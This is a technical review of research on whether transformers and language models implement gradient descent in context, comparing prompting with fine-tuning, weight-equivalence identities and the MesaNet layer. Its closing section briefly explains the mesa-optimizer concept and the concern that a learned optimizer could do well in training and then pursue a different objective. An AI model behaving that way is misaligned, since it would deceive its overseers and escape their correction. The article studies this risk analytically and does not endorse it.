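|---|---|
| Matching | 2 |
| One gradient step | 2 |
| Least squares | 1 |

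The extra copy doesn't change the least-squares solution here, because that solution already fits both examples perfectly, but the other two methods count the copied example twice.

The experimenter should also test the opposite kind of task, with more pairs than dimensions and targets that follow no linear rule. If the query repeats one of the inputs, a sharp matching head returns its target, while a linear fit returns a compromise between all the pairs. Testing both kinds matters because a model might fit a linear rule when one exists and look up the matching target otherwise.

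A correct extrapolation is informative only if the rule also changes from one sequence to the next, because a model that has memorised "double it" will answer 6 for the query 3 without using its context. When von Oswald and colleagues trained models on sequences that all followed the same matrix, even a single linear attention layer did far better than one gradient step, and they found no evidence of the proposed learning algorithm. The models had apparently stored the matrix in their weights.

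These tests suit models that read and predict continuous vectors. Language models need less direct tests, because words have no sign to reverse and even a slight change to a word may turn it into something the model has never seen.

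## Whether language models run gradient descent in context

Researchers who study a small regression model choose its task, so they know that the temporary model should be linear, that it should reduce a squared error, and which vectors are the inputs and targets. They don't know any of this for a language model. Its tokens are discrete, the same weights handle translation, trivia and program code, and there is no known error that it reduces while reading a prompt. To show that it learns from the prompt by gradient descent, researchers would have to identify such an error and a temporary model inside the network, then show that the temporary model changes along the error's gradient.

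Many prompts don't look like fitting problems. The forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* gives the example of a list of countries and capitals that ends with a question about Germany. The other capitals don't provide the answer, "Berlin", which the model learned in training. The examples mainly indicate that the model should answer the question rather than, say, continue with more questions. A regression prompt, by contrast, contains everything needed to work out the rule.

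Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated sequences are continuous and lack the deep hierarchical structure of language. The original regression study's first author, in a comment on the forum post *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, limits the study's claim to the simple problems it examined.

### Comparing examples in a prompt with fine-tuning

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued early on that real language models do something similar to gradient descent in context. They compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on those examples.

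Their argument starts from linear attention. If we drop the softmax, a head's output for the query $q$ is

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_{i} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q ,$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the examples and $W_0$ is the same kind of sum over the query's own text. A gradient step also adds a sum of such products to a weight matrix, each made from an error signal and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. But every linear attention head fits this formula, whatever it does, and nothing in the formula makes its values prediction errors. The case therefore depends on the experiments.

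The experiments used two GPT-style models and six text-classification datasets, with up to 32 examples per task. Fine-tuning took one gradient step per example, in the same order as in the prompt, and updated only the key and value matrices. The changes from fine-tuning and from putting examples in the prompt were both measured relative to the model without any examples.

| Measure | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Comparison |
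|---|---|---|---|
| Answers corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention scores within the query text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

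The percentages in the first row are weaker evidence than they look that learning from examples in the prompt works like fine-tuning. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, the smaller model with examples in its prompt was right 92.7% of the time overall and 91.8% of the time on the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. Given its overall accuracy, it would probably have got most of those cases right even if the two methods worked quite differently. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9% on this dataset, which is a large gap if the two methods are versions of the same process.

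The similarities in the other rows are positive but low, and random changes are an easy baseline to beat. The critical forum post points out that a random change usually makes a model worse, while both examples and fine-tuning make it better. Two changes that improve a model may resemble each other more than either resembles a random change, even if different mechanisms produce them.

Dai and colleagues also borrowed momentum from gradient descent, adding a running average of past values to the attention output. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They note that the running average also strengthens attention's preference for recent tokens, which is known to help language models. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that attention performs gradient descent.

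### Untrained models get similar scores

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-weight model and added a better control, the same network before training. An untrained network can't learn from examples, so a learning algorithm learned in pretraining can't explain any similarity it shows.

On five datasets, the changes in attention output had an average similarity of about 0.09 in both the trained and the untrained network. For the changes in attention scores, the average similarity was 0.22 in the trained network and 0.15 in the untrained one, but it was clearly higher in the trained network on only three datasets. Most, but perhaps not all, of the apparent match therefore comes from the architecture and the way of measuring.

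Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original measure of attention output. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose the output without examples is $z$, with length one, and we separately add to it two random vectors, each about 1.7 times as long as $z$ and at right angles to $z$ and to each other. The similarity between these two changes should be zero. But both results are twice as long as $z$, so the scaling halves them, and subtracting $z$ then leaves $-z/2$ in both. This shared part raises the similarity to 1/4, which is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

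The way information moves between layers also gives reason to doubt that a forward pass imitates fine-tuning. When a model reads examples, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in fine-tuning the update to a layer also depends on the layers after it. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning without this dependence, in which each layer predicts the next token and is updated using only its own prediction. This raised the similarity between fine-tuning and in-context learning from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output, and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. These similarities are still low, and the new method's larger gradients may explain part of the increase.

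These results are evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model. They don't test von Oswald and colleagues' proposal, in which the gradient steps apply to a small temporary model and each layer needs only the output of earlier ones.

### Order, weights and accuracy

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes the claim that some setting of a Transformer's weights makes it run gradient descent on its context from the claim that pretraining on text leads to such a setting. Constructions prove the first claim, and regression experiments show that training directly on the task can find such weights, but neither shows that pretraining on text finds them.

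One of their arguments is that gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas a language model's answers often change when someone reorders the examples in the prompt. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning, and then order matters. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes theoretical work in which a causal mask leads to such a one-at-a-time method, whose steps don't shrink and which may never reach the best fit.

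Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They tested LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. Its predictions varied more when the examples were reordered in the prompt than when they were reordered in fine-tuning on one example at a time. This makes it unlikely that in-context learning closely matches ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against a temporary model inside the network, whose learning rule could be more sensitive to order.

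They also argue that the hand-built weights are unrealistic. In a model with LLaMA's vector size, the query and key matrices of von Oswald and colleagues' construction would each have about 67 million entries, only 4,096 of them nonzero. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the vectors in the residual stream and adjust the matrices to match, the attention layer computes the same thing with hardly any zeros, so a lack of zeros doesn't rule out the algorithm.

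They also object that the construction's learning rate depends on the number of examples, which isn't known when the weights are set. But softmax attention can avoid this problem.

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues either put one to eight examples from four datasets in LLaMA-7B's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 200 passes. Prompting gave higher accuracy in most settings. The ten most likely next tokens also overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well, with accuracy on news classification rising from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512.

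One weakness of the comparison is that 200 passes over eight examples can easily overfit, whereas the proposed algorithm takes only a few steps. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, as a stand-in for the temporary model. But von Oswald and colleagues place that model in the activations, which change with every prompt, so fine-tuning a weight matrix doesn't reproduce their proposal.

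### Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

More recent theory covers ordinary softmax Transformers, but its claim is weaker. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a context affects a Transformer block in the same way as a small change to the block's feed-forward weights.

Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a query without the context, and $a_C$ its output with the context. The feed-forward network first multiplies this output by a matrix $W$. To get the same result without the context, we can add

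$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

to $W$, because then $(W+\Delta W)\,a = W a + W(a_C - a) = W a_C$. Of all the changes that satisfy this equation, it is the smallest. The formula here is for a simplified block, and for one with residual connections Dherin and colleagues add a second correction, to a vector.

For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a = (1, 0)$ and $a_C = (1, 2)$. Then

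$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the altered matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), as required. But it leaves (0, 1) unchanged. If the context also affects a query whose attention output is (0, 1), that query needs a different $\Delta W$. Fitting a linear model to some examples, by contrast, gives one matrix that works for every new input.

As a model reads more tokens, the equivalent weights change in steps, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. They point out that any sequence of additive changes can take this form. Suppose a number goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4. With a learning rate of 1, the first change is a gradient step on the loss $-2w$ and the second is a step on the loss $w$. We chose each loss to fit a change that had already happened, so neither explains why the number changed.

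The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network or a model that only copies, so it can't be evidence that a model has learned a learning algorithm. The one-layer regression experiments provide better evidence because training could have produced weights that didn't match a gradient step.

Dherin and colleagues also tested the equivalent weight changes in a Transformer trained on linear regression. These changes reduced the test error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and they pointed in similar directions to the changes from fine-tuning. In a one-layer model, they computed a single weight change from up to 100 queries and applied it to new ones. The more queries they used, the better this change reproduced the effect of the context. A fixed change that works for new queries is closer to what we usually mean by learning. But these models,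 too, had been trained on regression, so the results don't show what happens in a model trained on text.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the comparison with training to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention can weight these answers by their scores, much as the reinforcement-learning method REINFORCE does. Like the earlier proofs, this one shows what attention can do with suitable weights, and the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Kaneko and Baldwin also measure how strong the match is in practice.

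### Building least squares into a language model

Another approach is to build the proposed algorithm into a language model and see whether it helps. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, did this with a faster version of the mesa-layer, the attention layer that solves a least-squares problem directly. Leaving out the factors that make older tokens count less, its output is

$$o_t = \Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\le t} k_i k_i^{\top} + \Lambda\Big)^{-1} q_t ,$$

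where $\Lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Without the inverse, this is linear attention. The layer uses an iterative solver to calculate the inverse's effect on the query, usually in 30 steps.

The researchers trained models with up to a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, using the same data and the same overall design for every type of layer. MesaNet's average perplexity on six text collections was 13.79, about the same as the softmax Transformer's and slightly better than the 14.03 of a linear-attention model with similar gates. The table shows the largest models' accuracy on other tests.

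| Test | Gated linear attention | MesaNet | Softmax Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information in the context | 39.6% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Reasoning tasks that need long context | 44.3% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Unscrambling words, with 100 examples | 7.3% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

MesaNet and the Transformer had similar perplexities overall, but MesaNet predicted better than the Transformer early in a text, up to somewhere beyond the 512th token, and worse after that. This fits the Transformer's large lead at finding information in the context, because there is more to copy late in a text.

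MesaNet shows that fitting a linear map from keys to values by least squares is useful for predicting text, but it doesn't show that an ordinary Transformer does this. The gains over linear attention may come from better lookup, because least squares also reduces interference between stored pairs. The Transformer's stronger recall doesn't rule out that it fits a linear model too, because MesaNet's weaker recall could be due entirely to its fixed-size memory.

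### What "mesa-optimizer" means

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for a model produced by training that is itself an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They worried mainly that a mesa-optimizer's objective might differ from the one used in training, so that it could perform well in training and then pursue something else.

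Von Oswald and colleagues use the word "mesa-optimisation" to emphasise that the model learns the algorithm during training rather than having it built in. Their models have something like an inner objective, which is the temporary linear model's squared error on the sequence so far, and a single trained linear layer takes a gradient step on it almost exactly. The layer does this by applying a fixed formula that usually reduces the error. This is a very limited kind of search, because the layer never calculates the error or compares one temporary model with another.

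The forum critic says that calling every attention layer an optimizer is like saying a rock in a pipe is trying to reduce the flow of water. This is a fair objection to Dai and colleagues' formula, which holds no matter what a head does. It applies less well to the regression models, whose match with gradient descent depends on the particular weights found in training.

The inner objective can also differ from the task. For example, when the sequence models were given lists of separate regression examples, they fitted pairs that were wrongly joined. Hubinger and colleagues described this general kind of mismatch, but here it only makes the prediction worse. The inner error covers only the current sequence, and the models don't choose between plans or have any aim beyond prediction that could outlast the prompt.

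MesaNet only partly fits the term, because its designers built in the solver and training determined only which keys and values to fit. Finding gradient steps in a language model would not show that it has goals of its own, and a model could pursue its own goals even if none of its layers took a gradient step.
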